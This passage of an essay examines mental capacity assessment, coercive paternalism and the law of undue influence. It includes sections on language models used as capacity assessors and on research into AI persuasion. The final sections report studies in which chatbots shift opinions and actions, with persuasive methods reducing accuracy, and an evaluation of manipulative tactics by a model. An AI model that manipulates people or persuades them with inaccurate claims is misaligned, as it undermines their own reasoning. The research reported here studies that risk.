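There is stronger evidence that, once patients are assessed, those who refuse an intervention are more likely to be found to lack capacity. In *Capacity in vacuo*, Spencer, Wilson and colleagues (2017) audited 72 assessments by a hospital psychiatry service. The odds of a finding of incapacity were 21.8 times as high if the patient did not agree to the proposed intervention, and 24.4 times as high if the decision had severe consequences. For example, if assessors found incapacity in 20% of the patients who agreed, an odds ratio of 21.8 would mean that they found it in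 about 85% of those who did not.

These ratios are imprecise because they come from only 72 assessments. Incapacity can also cause refusal, for example when a delirious man thinks the nurse is poisoning him. But incapable patients in Raymont's study tended to trust their doctors, so confusion may not explain the whole difference.

Some doctors admit that their own values affect their findings. *Value-impregnated factual claims may undermine medical decision-making* describes a survey about patients who wanted assisted suicide instead of life-saving chemotherapy. Of the physicians who answered, 26.1% said their values influenced their judgement of a patient's capacity "rather much" or "very much", and 22.4% said their values had no influence. Some of the second group may not have noticed the influence. In the same survey, 15.9% took the outcome approach, wanting to be personally convinced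 that assisted suicide was the best option before they would call the patient competent.

*Confronting Patients' Refusal to Undergo Treatment* surveyed Lithuanian physicians about why they would treat a patient who had refused. The most common reason in all four samples was that the patient was not competent to decide. The answers don't show whether these doctors overrule only patients they have already found incompetent, or decide to treat and then give incompetence as the reason.

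### KK and the pull to protect

KK was an 82-year-old widow with Parkinson's disease, vascular dementia and paralysis down her left side. She wanted to leave her nursing home and return to her rented bungalow. 39 Essex Chambers' *CC v KK & STCC* (2012) reports that an independent psychiatrist and all the professionals thought she lacked capacity to decide where to live. The 1,097 calls she had made on her emergency line between January and July 2011 influenced their view. She had apparently made some of them because she wanted someone to talk to at night.

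After hearing KK give evidence, Mr Justice Baker held that the council had not proved its case. She knew that she would need carers four times a day and would be at greater risk alone at night. She said that if she fell and died on the floor, "then I die on the floor". She had also chosen to miss some daily visits to the bungalow because of bad weather, which Baker took as clear evidence that she could weigh one thing against another.

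Baker had warned in 2011 about the pull towards the safer outcome, which he later called the "protection imperative", a phrase he took from another judge. He thought professionals could give too much weight to KK's physical safety and too little to the comfort of her own home, and then mistake her different priorities for an inability to weigh information. He said courts must also guard against sympathy for someone who longs to go home.

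The council had not worked out all the support KK could have had in the bungalow. Baker held that this undermined the experts' assessments, because KK should have been choosing between the nursing home and a return home with all practicable help. Whoever controls the options can therefore make a reasonable wish look reckless, even if the assessor applies the functional test correctly.

Barristers at 39 Essex Chambers described KK's case as one of relatively few in which a court had disagreed with the consensus of professionals. They thought the result might have been very different if KK had not given evidence.

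### Confidence without feedback

Most assessors think they do the job well. *Experiences of assessing mental capacity in England and Wales* (Ariyo, McWilliams and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 611 professionals, half of them social workers. Respondents rated their own competence at 3.94 out of 5 on average, and those who carried out more assessments rated themselves more highly. But this confidence is weak evidence of skill, because if nobody reviews assessors' findings, they cannot learn from experience which ones were wrong.

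The same professionals said they lacked time and private rooms, and some had to assess people before anyone knew what the options were, as happened to KK. One psychiatrist called the "weighing up" part of the test "entirely subjective". Only nine respondents used a tool designed to assess capacity, while 46 used general screening tests for cognitive impairment. The respondents were volunteers, so they were probably more interested in the subject than most of their colleagues.

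Professionals also disagree about who should assess capacity. In *Mental capacity assessment in the multi-professional real world*, an interview study, many of the 44 participants stressed the importance of seeing the whole person and thought their own profession was best placed to do so.

### Language models as assessors

Software is not under pressure to finish a shift or free a hospital bed, so it might seem to avoid some of these problems. *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment* (Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which were current at the end of 2025. The models read anonymised summaries of 234 adults whom Turkish courts had referred to one hospital. For each person, a board of three medical specialists had already recommended full guardianship, a different measure or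 no guardianship.

Agreement between the models and the board, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.60 to 0.73. Gemini matched the board most often, in 86.3% of cases. The board had recommended full guardianship for 65.8% of the people, so a program that always recommended full guardianship would have matched it that often, with a kappa of 0. When the researchers repeated the test about a month later, each model gave the same answer as before in at least 94% of cases.

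The models did worst with 27 people for whom the board had recommended guardianship under Article 408 of the Turkish Civil Code, which covers adults who request it because of problems such as old age or serious illness. The models chose this measure in only about 30% of those cases and frequently recommended the more restrictive full guardianship instead. Article 408 requires a request from the person, but the summaries given to the models did not say whether there had been one.

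The models never met these people and worked from summaries that included the specialists' clinical findings, such as impaired insight and judgement. The study therefore tested whether a model could reach the specialists' conclusion from their findings, but most of the difficulty in KK's case lay in the findings. Guardianship under Turkish law also depends on whether people can manage their affairs in general, while capacity under the MCA is assessed one decision at a time.

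In a smaller part of the study, two specialists reviewed 60 cases with and without a model's help. They revised 6.7% of their recommendations with help and 13.3% without it. Aydogan and colleagues suggest that the models may have made decisions more consistent. The specialists may also have questioned themselves less once they had seen a model's output.

Some tests require models to judge what should be done instead of whether the person has capacity. *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* compared three models with a panel of physicians on 44 invented cases, each requiring a yes or no. In one, David, a 79-year-old man with chest pain and a history of heart attack, refuses help from an ambulance crew. He is distressed but knows who and where he is. The question is whether the crew should take him to hospital. A "yes" could mean either that David lacks capacity or that he has it but the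 crew should overrule him.

### What the remedies can fix

Structured tools make assessors ask about the same things. For *Standardization of criteria in MacCAT‐T and MacCAT‐CR*, Karneboge, von Boehn and Haberstroh (2025) asked 21 experts what patients need to understand about a new type of Alzheimer's drug. They reached consensus on 88% of the proposed risks and 90% of the benefits. A shared list would make it harder for an assessor to leave out an obvious consequence, but according to the same article, only 4% of psychiatrists use tools such as the MacCAT-T.

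Even when assessors use a standard tool, someone must decide how high a patient has to score to count as capable. *Assessing the Competence of Persons With Alzheimer's Disease in Providing Informed Consent* applied two sets of cut-offs to the same patients' results. With cut-offs based on how healthy people scored, 31 patients failed on at least one ability. With cut-offs based on expert judgement, 23 did. Whether the other eight counted as capable depended on the choice of cut-offs.

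Some tools are also less accurate than an experienced doctor. *Assessment of the capacity to consent to treatment in patients* (Fassassi, Bianchi and colleagues, 2009) compared a structured questionnaire and the judgement of experienced clinicians with a senior psychiatrist's findings in a Swiss hospital. The psychiatrist found only 14 patients incapable. The questionnaire identified 36% of them, and the clinicians identified 57%.

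Written reasons let someone else see how an assessor reached a finding, but only two of the 72 assessments that Spencer and colleagues audited met their standard for documentation, both in the month when staff were receiving training. The form could usefully also ask whether the assessor would have doubted the patient's capacity if the patient had agreed rather than refused. Screening everyone would treat refusing and agreeing patients alike, but it would make many people prove their capacity when there was no reason to doubt it.

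**Independent assessors** have less to gain from the result, but they usually know the person less well. Psychologists surveyed by Ariyo and colleagues complained about this when other teams asked them for second opinions. An assessor who is independent of the council can still depend on it for information. KK's psychiatrist was independent, but the council had not established what support KK could have at home.

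An advocate can ask about missing options and help the person put her case. The MCA provides for independent mental capacity advocates, but a social worker in the survey said they were hard to get because of their huge caseloads. Courts can hear from the person directly and overrule everyone else, but they are slow. KK brought her challenge in September 2011 and had her final hearing in May 2012. In the case of the widow and her drip, a court could not have helped in time unless the doctors had been willing to wait.

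### When no assessor is independent of the abler party

All these remedies rely on someone outside the conflict who can check the assessor's work. That person can be less expert than the assessor. Baker knew less psychiatry than the psychiatrist he disagreed with, but he could listen to KK, compare her reasoning with other people's and notice that nobody had described the full care package. He could do so partly because people outside the council know what home care involves. If the council had been the only source of information about what was possible, he might not have realised that anything was missing.

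Adding assessors reduces errors only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three assessors are each wrong 10% of the time and the majority decides. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). If all three rely on the same adviser and make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time. The three language models in the Turkish study came from different companies but had the same weakness with Article 408, so a vote among them might have given those 27 people little protection.

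Structured tools and written reasons would have a similar weakness. If a more capable party designed the interview, chose the cut-off and wrote the record, it could produce a file in which nobody else could find a fault. An advocate who had to ask that party what the alternatives were could do little more than repeat the person's wishes.

The burden of proof would still offer some protection, because a court does not need greater expertise to find that a challenger has failed to prove incapacity. But the court would have to refuse to treat the more able party's assessment as sufficient proof, however accurate that party had been in the past. Some people who lacked capacity would then keep the right to make decisions they could not make, and the court could not reliably identify them.

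## Cognitive biases as a case for coercive paternalism

An adult who passes every test of capacity may still smoke, borrow too much or save nothing for old age, and later wish someone had stopped them. In *Against Autonomy*, the American philosopher Sarah Conly (2013) argues that the law should sometimes step in. She would ban cigarettes, make restaurants serve smaller portions, raise compulsory savings and limit how much people can borrow. She calls this coercive paternalism, and it would override choices that the MCA leaves people free to make.

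### Conly's argument

In outline, the argument runs:

1. People predictably fail to reach their own ends, because common biases lead them to choose poor means.
2. Coercion sometimes helps them reach those ends at an acceptable cost.
3. Respect for people does not require others to leave them to fail.
4. Therefore the government may sometimes force competent adults to do what is good for them.

Conly bases the first premise on decades of research by psychologists and economists. Employees tend to stay in a pension plan if their employer enrols them automatically. If they have to ask to join, they tend not to get round to it, even though joining is easy and plainly worthwhile. Smokers may reason that because their first ten cigarettes did them no harm, the next ten years' worth won't either.

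Levy (2012) points out in *Ecological Engineering* that people are also bad at predicting what will make them happy. He cites a study of people with locked-in syndrome, an almost total paralysis after a stroke. On a scale from −5 (the worst time of their lives) to +5 (the best), they rated the previous two weeks at about 2 on average, much as healthy people did. Perhaps the 83-year-old widow would also be happier in the care home than she expects. But the paralysed patients' ratings varied far more than healthy people's, and some were very low, so the average is a poor guide to how any one person would feel.

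The second premise comes with four conditions. The activity must conflict with people's own long-term ends, and the measure must work. Its benefits must outweigh its drawbacks, including the distress of being forced. It must also be the most efficient option. Conly's clearest example is New York City's 2008 ban on restaurants' use of added trans fats, which increase the risk of heart disease. The city had first spent a year trying to persuade restaurants to stop using them, but about half of those it could check continued. After the ban, fewer than 2% used them. Diners lost nothing they valued, because other fats taste as good. The ban is therefore easy to defend, but it offers little guidance on whether to ban cigarettes, which many people enjoy.

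To support the third premise, Conly imagines a man about to drink antifreeze that he thinks is a sports drink. She warns him, he doesn't believe her, and she grabs his arm. She thinks it would be cruel to respect his decision and let him drink it. She thinks many smokers are in a similar position, because they know the statistics but don't really appreciate them. The comparison suits a smoker who thinks cigarettes are harmless better than one who accepts the risk and likes smoking, because the man would put the antifreeze down if he believed the warning.

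### A dollar on Tuesday or two on Wednesday

Present bias is the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. In Levy's example, someone asked on Monday prefers $2 on Wednesday to $1 on Tuesday, but when Tuesday comes, she takes the $1.

Economists often describe this with two numbers, beta (β) and delta (δ). If *u*₀ is what she gets today, *u*₁ what she gets tomorrow, and so on, then:

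value today = *u*₀ + β(δ*u*₁ + δ²*u*₂ + …)

Delta measures ordinary patience and reduces the value of a reward a little for each day's delay. Beta is an additional discount on everything that is not immediate. With β = 0.4 and δ = 0.99, the two rewards have these values:

| When she values them | $1 on Tuesday | $2 on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| Tuesday | 1.00 | 0.79 |

Beta causes the reversal. If β were 1, she would prefer to wait on both days if δ was above 0.5 and on neither day if it was below, so an impatient person can still be consistent.

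Conly uses a distinction from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein between the planner, who writes a shopping list at home, and the doer, who stands hungry at the bakery counter. The planner can't reliably hold her future self to a private rule, but a law can, so on Monday she would vote for a law that locked her money away until Wednesday.

But the model does not show that Monday's preference is the right one. Economists who treat β as an error judge her welfare as if β were 1, which favours Monday's choice. They can point out that she is not tempted on Monday, and that by Wednesday she often regrets taking the dollar. But by Wednesday she has already enjoyed the dollar and only its cost remains, so her regret is weak evidence that she chose wrongly. She may also have learned something since Monday, such as how hungry she would be on Tuesday. If a law had made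 her wait, she might have resented it on Tuesday as much as she regrets her choice on Wednesday.

### Nudging instead of forcing

Thaler and Sunstein accepted much of the same psychology in *Nudge* (2008), but wanted to leave people every option. For example, an employer can enrol staff in a pension and let them opt out, and a shop can put fruit by the till and still sell chocolate. Thaler and Sunstein regard the right to opt out as a safeguard against planners' mistakes.

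Conly calls nudging "the worst of both worlds", because nudges manipulate people and still leave them free to ruin their health. The charge of manipulation is weaker if a nudge still works when people know about it. The review *Emotion Beyond Bias* reports that people are just as susceptible to a nudge when they are told about it, but that their susceptibility does depend on whether they already wanted the option.

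Estimates of how well nudges work have fallen sharply. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens et al., 2022) combined 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. If outcomes follow a bell curve, about 67% of people who received such a nudge would do better than the average person who did not. But the analysis also found moderate publication bias, meaning that studies of successful nudges were more likely to be published than studies of failed ones.

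Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the data with a method that averages several statistical models of this bias. The effect fell to 0.04, or to 0.11 when they used only the most precise estimate from each study. If outcomes follow a bell curve, only about 52% or 54% of nudged people would then do better than the average person without a nudge. The corrected average was zero for nudges that gave people information and for those about money. The evidence was inconclusive for changes to the structure of a choice, such as a new default. Effects still varied in most areas, so some nudges may work even if the average one does not.

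Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) draws on that variation to dispute the near-zero average. The models behind the average assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. Since 91% of the recorded effects are positive, this assumption implies that many nudges backfired and nobody published the results. But most nudges may do very little while a few do a lot, and the data cannot show which explanation is right. One of the largest effects came from a cafeteria where customers ate more when the portions were bigger. This is better evidence for Conly's proposal to limit portions than for nudging in general.

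In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) largely avoided the problem of unpublished failures by including every trial run by two of the largest American nudge units, which test nudges for governments. Across 126 trials covering 23 million people, the average nudge increased the share of people who did what it encouraged by 1.4 percentage points, a relative increase of 8%. In trials published in academic journals, the average increase was 8.7 points, or 33.4% in relative terms. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the difference to selective publication, made worse by trials too small to detect modest effects reliably.

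An extra 14 people in 1,000 may easily justify the cost of a letter. But about 20% of American adults still smoked when Conly was writing, despite heavy taxes and years of health education. Effects of this size would leave most of them smoking. The evidence therefore supports her view that gentle methods often achieve little, but it does not show that a ban would achieve more or that its benefits would outweigh its drawbacks.

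### Whether the biases are errors

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer questions the research behind Conly's first premise. He argues that many supposed biases are sensible responses to a situation, or result from the way researchers present a problem.

In one of Conly's examples, people are more likely to choose a medical procedure described as having a 20% chance of success than one described as having an 80% chance of failure, though the two descriptions are logically equivalent. But a surgeon who talks about success may be hinting that she recommends the operation, so a patient who responds to her wording may be using real information.

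Gigerenzer has also found that people reason much better about probabilities when they see counts instead of percentages. Percentages make it hard to see how an accurate assessor's findings of incapacity could be wrong half the time, but a table of 1,000 people makes it fairly obvious. If the errors come from how the information is presented, a clearer explanation would correct them and compulsion is unnecessary.

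This reply is strong against experiments on wording and probability but weaker against the pension example. An employee who wants to join the plan, knows that it is worthwhile and leaves the form in a drawer for ten years is failing by her own standards. Conly could drop many of the laboratory biases from her argument and still rely on cases like this.

### What planners know and what they want

The economists Mario Rizzo and Douglas Glenn Whitman doubt that planners know enough to help. To correct someone's present bias, a planner would need to know how strong it is, whether the person already compensates for it (perhaps by keeping no cigarettes at home), and whether another bias offsets it.

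Suppose 100 people enjoy a snack that gives each 10 units of pleasure. It later does 16 units of harm to each of 70 people and 4 units to each of the other 30. A ban spares the 70 a total of 420 units of net harm and deprives the 30 of 180 units of net pleasure. The ban passes a cost–benefit test, so the second premise is true of the group as a whole, but it is false of the 30 people whom the ban leaves worse off by their own standards.

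Rizzo and Whitman also predict a slippery slope, because officials have biases too. People tend to favour whatever looks like the middle option. If the speed limit is 45 and the alternatives are 35 and 25, 35 seems moderate, and once everyone is used to 35, 25 does too. Officials can't use "welfare" to decide where to stop, because the concept is too vague.

Conly replies that criminal law also depends on vague concepts, such as harm and desert, and that people rightly keep it despite its mistakes. The comparison is not quite fair, because without a paternalistic law each person decides for herself, which is much better than letting robbers decide what happens to their victims, as they would if robbery were legal.

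The economist Edward Glaeser thinks officials would make worse decisions than the people they want to protect. A buyer has more reason than an official to get her own purchase right, and more reason to study that purchase than to study the candidates in an election. Lobbyists can also sway a few officials more easily than the whole public.

Conly answers that the buyer is also the one who is tempted. A woman who imagines the parties she will give in a grand new house is likely to overestimate what she can afford, while a legislator who will never live there can look at the figures calmly. Conly adds that lobbyists distort every kind of law, and that the remedy is to restrain them.

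The point about temptation is good, but officials face temptations too, such as re-election. Conly accepts that American marijuana laws had enormous costs and few benefits, and that legislators kept them anyway. She blames moral disapproval and fear of violence rather than paternalism. She may be right about their motives, but legislators with the power to protect people from themselves can easily describe their disapproval as concern for people's welfare.

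### Whether there is a preference to serve

Thaler and Sunstein want to help people choose as they would with complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and no lack of willpower. The economist Robert Sugden questions whether anyone could know what that choice would be. Someone who takes fruit when it comes first in the cafeteria and cake when cake comes first may have no underlying preference between them that the order could distort. Sugden would rather give people the opportunity to act on whatever they want at the time. On his view, someone who takes the dollar on Tuesday makes her own choice, because she wants it then.

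Conly distinguishes ends from means. People change their minds about means when someone words a question differently, but most of them steadily want to be healthy and reasonably prosperous, and nobody comes to think cancer is acceptable. The small effects in government trials give her some support, since people ought to be easier to influence if their preferences depended entirely on how choices were presented.

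But even stable ends do not determine how much of one a person should give up for another. The widow has wanted both her safety and her garden for years, and until she ranks them, no one can tell whether staying is a good means to her ends. A planner who ranks them for her is deciding her priorities as well as correcting her choice of means. The same is true of a smoker who wants both a long life and her cigarettes.

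### Cholbi on insult

Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, objects to paternalism even when the paternalist is right. A paternalist substitutes her judgement for someone else's because she thinks hers is better. Cholbi thinks this intrudes on the other person's ability to reason, and so insults them.

Cholbi divides this ability into three powers: recognising an option as worth considering, weighing it against others, and carrying out the choice. Suppose a woman wants to keep a friend from drinking. She might prevent him from considering alcohol, exaggerate its dangers while he is deciding, or wait until he has decided not to drink and then lie about an invitation to a bar. Cholbi ranks these from most to least objectionable, because each shows less mistrust of the friend's reasoning than the one before. By that standard, a cigarette ban, which has to treat all smokers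 alike, does little wrong to those who have decided to stop but keep failing, and more to those who have weighed the risks and want to continue.

Conly denies that an accurate estimate of someone's abilities is an insult. A stranger who shouts "You are fat!" insults a man, but a doctor who kindly advises him to lose weight does not. She also thinks nobody has to feel inferior, because everyone, including legislators, has these biases.

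Cholbi replies that anyone who can reason can also reason badly, so respect for the ability cannot depend on using it well. He draws on Ian Carter's argument against ranking people who are above the minimum level of that ability. But he considers paternalism only presumptively wrong, and allows that a large enough benefit might justify it. He and Conly therefore disagree less about whether coercion can ever be right than about what counts against it. Conly counts the distress and other bad effects it causes, while Cholbi also counts the intrusion itself, even if the person never minds.

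### Could a bias that everyone shares show incapacity?

Conly thinks competent and incompetent people differ only in degree, and that the law may sometimes coerce both. She does not argue that smokers lack capacity. She also wants legislatures to do the coercing, rather than individuals who interfere in one another's lives as they see fit.

An assessor under the MCA could not use shared biases to reach the same result. The Act's benchmark is the ordinary adult, so a person can be as impatient or as easily swayed by wording as everyone else and still meet it. Section 2 also requires an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, and biases that are normal in healthy minds are neither. Lord Stephens did hold JB to what people ought to consider about consent, but this required JB to understand a fact, not to reason without bias.

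However, an illness or injury might make a common bias much stronger. Suppose a man needs a painful treatment to save his foot. He rates the pain as a loss of 30 units and losing the foot as a loss of 100, and δ is 1 for simplicity. If his β were 0.7, he would count the later loss of the foot as 70 and accept the treatment. After a brain injury his β is 0.2, so when the nurse arrives he counts that loss as 20 and refuses. Yet every evening he plans to accept the treatment the next day, because the pain is then also in the future, and he discounts it to 6.

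An assessor would have some reason to think he could not use what he knew about his foot. The evidence would be that he was far more impatient than ordinary adults, kept abandoning his own plans and had not been like this before the injury. No clinic measures beta, so the assessor would have to learn this from his behaviour and from people who knew him.

Assessors should also allow for shared biases when they explain a decision. If wording sways ordinary adults, a doctor who tells a patient only the chance of success has not helped her decide as well as he could. He should also tell her the chance of failure, preferably as a number of people out of 100.

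### If the planners were not human

Several of these criticisms rely on the weaknesses of human planners. Rizzo and Whitman's slippery slope depends on officials drifting towards the middle option, which an unbiased planner would not do. A planner who knew every person's habits and tastes could exempt the 30 people whom the snack ban harmed. The lobbyists Glaeser describes might have no effect on such a planner, but his worry about incentives would remain, because a planner can judge perfectly and still not care about the people it governs.

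Gigerenzer's objection does not depend on who the planner is. A better planner might even agree with him and find fewer errors to correct. If Sugden is right that people often have no settled preference, no planner could discover one in those cases, however much it knows. Cholbi's objection applies even if the planner has better judgement than the person it overrules.

A planner without human biases would also weaken Conly's defences. She answers the charge of inequality by saying that lawmakers are as fallible as everyone else, so the research doesn't justify any group ruling the rest. That answer fails if the planner lacks those biases. She would also leave people free to choose their own spouses and careers, partly because nobody can predict who will succeed. A film studio's verdict on Fred Astaire began "can't sing, can't act", and J. K. Rowling received twelve rejection slips. If a planner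 could make such predictions reliably, Conly's cost–benefit test would protect those choices only while people's unhappiness at losing them outweighed the benefits.

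## Undue influence by a dominant adviser

A planner with very good judgement might not need to force anyone, because people who trusted it would take its advice. They could all have capacity under the MCA, since they would understand their options and could give reasons for what they chose, but the choices might be more the planner's than their own. English law deals with this through the doctrine of undue influence, which lets a court undo a gift or contract that someone obtained by pressure or by abusing another person's trust.

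### Miss Allcard's gift

In *Allcard v Skinner*, a woman joined an Anglican sisterhood and gave it almost all her property. She later left, and in 1885 she sued to get the property back. ICLR's *Allcard v. Skinner* lists the convent's rules of poverty and obedience among the subjects of the case.

In February 1887 The Spectator reported that she had lost before the first judge. The evidence showed that she was "unusually intelligent", had taken good advice (though not from a lawyer), knew exactly what she was doing, and had signed cheques for years to carry out the gift. She would easily have passed a test of capacity.

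The Court of Appeal took a different view that July. Miss Allcard had been bound to obey the head of the sisterhood and could not consult outsiders without permission. The judges thought that so large a gift, made under that kind of influence, could not stand unless the sisterhood showed that she had acted independently. She still lost because most of the judges thought she had waited too long to sue.

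### One gift, step by step

The modern rules come from the House of Lords' decision in *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), which covered eight appeals about wives who had mortgaged their share of the family home to secure their husbands' business debts. Lord Nicholls explained that a court looks at how someone came to form an intention and asks whether it can fairly treat their consent as "the expression of a person's free will".

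Suppose the 83-year-old widow gives £180,000 of her £200,000 savings to the financial adviser who has managed her money since her husband died. Nobody doubts she had capacity to make the gift. A year later she regrets it and goes to court.

She could try to prove actual undue influence, which means overt pressure, such as a threat to abandon her affairs unless she paid. But she may have no evidence of a threat, or there may have been none. As Nicholls pointed out, a person who trusts someone to look after her interests may agree to whatever he proposes without any persuasion. Lawyers call abuse of such a relationship presumed undue influence, because the court infers it from the circumstances.

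To raise that inference, the widow must prove that she relied on the adviser in financial matters. If he had been her solicitor or doctor, the law would have conclusively presumed that he had influence over her. Nicholls did not list financial advisers among his examples of such relationships, so she needs evidence, such as years of letters in which she agreed to everything he suggested.

The donor must also prove that the gift calls for an explanation. In *Allcard*, Lord Justice Lindley asked whether a gift was too large to be explained by friendship, charity or other ordinary motives. Such motives could explain a bottle of whisky at Christmas but not a gift of nine-tenths of her savings. Like an unwise choice in capacity law, a large gift justifies a closer look but does not settle the case.

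If she proves both points, the court will normally infer that the adviser abused her trust unless he produces evidence that the decision was her own. The overall burden of proof stays with her, but the inference gives her a real advantage. This is fair because he knows what he told her and he has the money.

A court can intervene even if the adviser never asked for the gift and behaved honestly. Estates Gazette's *Pesticcio v Huet and others* reports that in 2004 the Court of Appeal, applying *Allcard*, held that its power to intervene did not depend on a dishonest or wrongful act.

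His best defence would be that she took independent advice, which *Hammond v Osborn and Another* (2002) calls "usually the crucial evidence". The advice also has to be good. *Inche Noriah v Shaik Allie Bin Omar* summarises a 1928 case in which a solicitor established that a woman understood her gift and made it freely, but did not find out that it was almost everything she owned or tell her that a will would achieve the same result better. The gift failed. The widow's solicitor should therefore ask what she will live on and explain that she can change a will later.

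Even if advice helps her understand the gift, it may not free her from the influence. *Niersmans v Pesticcio*, a summary of the 2004 judgment, quotes a requirement that advice be "relevant and effective to free the donor" from that influence. If the solicitor saw her alone, explained everything and found that she had her own reasons for the gift, the court would probably let it stand. If she had no independent advice, she would probably get her money back.

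### What independent advice can do

In *Etridge*, the Court of Appeal had required a solicitor to make sure the wife was free from improper influence, and to stop acting for her if he was not satisfied. Nicholls thought this went much too far. Quoting a 1911 judgment, he said independent advice does not mean "independent and competent approval". A solicitor must meet the wife without her husband, explain the documents and the risk of losing her home, tell her she has a choice and check that she wants to go ahead. He should refuse to act only if it is glaringly obvious that someone is grievously wronging her. Otherwise she may make a financially unwise decision for her own reasons, as she could under the MCA.

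The wives' lawyers had argued that such advice was often a charade. Lord Bingham accepted that it had limits. He expected that if solicitors did what the judges required, the risk of a husband misleading his wife would almost disappear, but the risk of him coercing her would only fall to an acceptable level. A wife who is afraid of her husband may fully understand the solicitor's advice and still sign.

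Some critics think the doctrine itself interferes too much. *Undue Influence and Will Substitutes* warns of discrimination and paternalism towards elderly people who make large gifts to relatives or friends. Spivack, an American scholar, would abolish undue influence in the law of wills, partly because she thinks it relies on false notions of selfhood and autonomy. Other people shape everyone's wishes, so a judge will never find a decision free of influence. The English rules on gifts partly avoid this problem, because Nicholls limited undue influence to influence that someone has misused. But judges still have to decide which motives are "ordinary", and a lonely woman may have good reasons for a gift that her children would find very surprising.

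### Miss T and her mother

Influence can also undermine a refusal of medical treatment. The Independent's *Decision on treatment did not cover emergency* describes how Miss T, 34 weeks pregnant, developed pneumonia after a road accident in July 1992. Her mother, a Jehovah's Witness, would not accept blood transfusions. After being alone with her mother, Miss T told staff that she did not want one either. They reassured her that patients did not often need a transfusion after a caesarean, and she signed a refusal. Her baby was stillborn, and she later became unconscious and needed blood.

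Miss T had never joined her mother's faith. According to Global Health Rights' *In re T (adult refusal of medical treatment)*, she had told her father and boyfriend that she was not a Jehovah's Witness, and her refusals of treatment came directly after conversations with her mother. She had also been taking strong medication.

The Court of Appeal allowed the transfusion. PolyU's *Re T (Adult: refusal of medical treatment)*, a case summary from a Hong Kong university, says the judges found that the patient, although competent, had been coerced by her mother. They also thought her refusal did not cover the emergency that followed, so the case does not show whether influence alone would have justified the transfusion if she had known she might die.

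Undue influence is harder to identify when the adviser is a parent, because parents also give children many of their values. If Miss T had shared her mother's faith since childhood, her refusal would have owed just as much to her mother, and doctors would have had to respect it. The timing of her refusals and what she had told other people were evidence that she had not made the decision for herself.

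### Protecting adults who have capacity

Courts normally consider undue influence after a gift or contract has been made, when someone asks them to undo it. The High Court can also act in advance through its inherent jurisdiction, a power judges developed without a statute. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Inherent Jurisdiction Note* (2016) quotes Mr Justice Munby's account of whom this power protects, which includes adults who are under constraint, subject to coercion or undue influence, or "for some other reason" unable to make a free choice.

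In *DL v A Local Authority* (2012), the Court of Appeal considered whether this power had survived the MCA. UK Human Rights Blog's *Vulnerable adults still protected by High Court’s “great safety net”* (2012) explains that the judges worked from assumed facts, many of which DL disputed. DL was in his fifties and lived with his parents, who were 90 and 85. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *DL v A Local Authority & Others*, he allegedly behaved aggressively towards them and controlled whom they saw. He also allegedly tried to coerce his father into giving him the house and pressed both parents to move his mother into a care home against her wishes.

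The Court of Appeal held that the power had survived. Law Gazette's *High Court* reports that one of the power's aims is "enhancing or liberating the autonomy" of the vulnerable adult. An order that stopped DL from threatening his parents would serve this aim, because they could then decide for themselves what to do with their house.

The objection is that the same power could bring back paternalism. Suesspicious Minds' *We’re only making plans for Nigel*, a lawyer's blog post, asks whether there is a bright line between a person's freedom to decide and the state's power to overrule her. Munby's "some other reason" does not provide one. If the widow passed the functional test, her son might claim that her gardener had undue influence over her. He might then ask a judge to order her into the care home for her own protection, which would take away the free choice that the order was supposed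 to restore.

The power is easiest to defend when judges use it against the person applying the pressure. They could also give the widow time away from the gardener and ask her again. If she still wanted to stay at home, overruling her would be hard paternalism, even if the court called it something else.

### How far AI advisers can move people

*Etridge* concerned husbands and *Re T* concerned a mother, but people now also take advice from chatbots. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) asked 76,977 British adults for their opinions before and after a conversation with one of 19 language models. Each model had been told to argue for a position on one of 707 political issues, and conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive standard model, a version of GPT-4o, moved opinions by almost 12 points on a 100-point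 scale, compared with a control group. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained.

Giving the models more information about the person added less than half a point to their persuasive effect on average. The models persuaded mainly by producing large amounts of apparently relevant information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. This is awkward for the law of undue influence, because someone who changes her mind after hearing 25 factual claims seems to have responded to reasons, even if some of the claims are false.

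Conversations with AI models can also lead people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. The approaches that changed opinions most were different from those that produced the most signatures. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, so the conversations often led people to act on views they already held. The researchers paid participants, and signing a petition is a small commitment.

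People seem to resist advice more when it is about money. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean employees to divide an imaginary pension among eleven products, then showed each of them either a more or a less aggressive AI recommendation. About 37% of the difference between the recommendations appeared in the final portfolios. If one adviser recommended putting 70% in risky products and the other 30%, their clients would typically end up about 15 percentage points apart (0.37 × 40). Adding a short explanation made no detectable difference.

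None of these experiments shows by itself that the influence was undue. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the legal distinction by contrasting rational persuasion, which gives people evidence they can examine, with manipulation, which bypasses their reasoning. The researchers tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, on questions of policy, finance and health. The model could change beliefs and behaviour, but how often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how often it succeeded. Counting the manipulative passages in a transcript could therefore mislead a judge about how much influence the model had.

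### What people ask chatbots to decide

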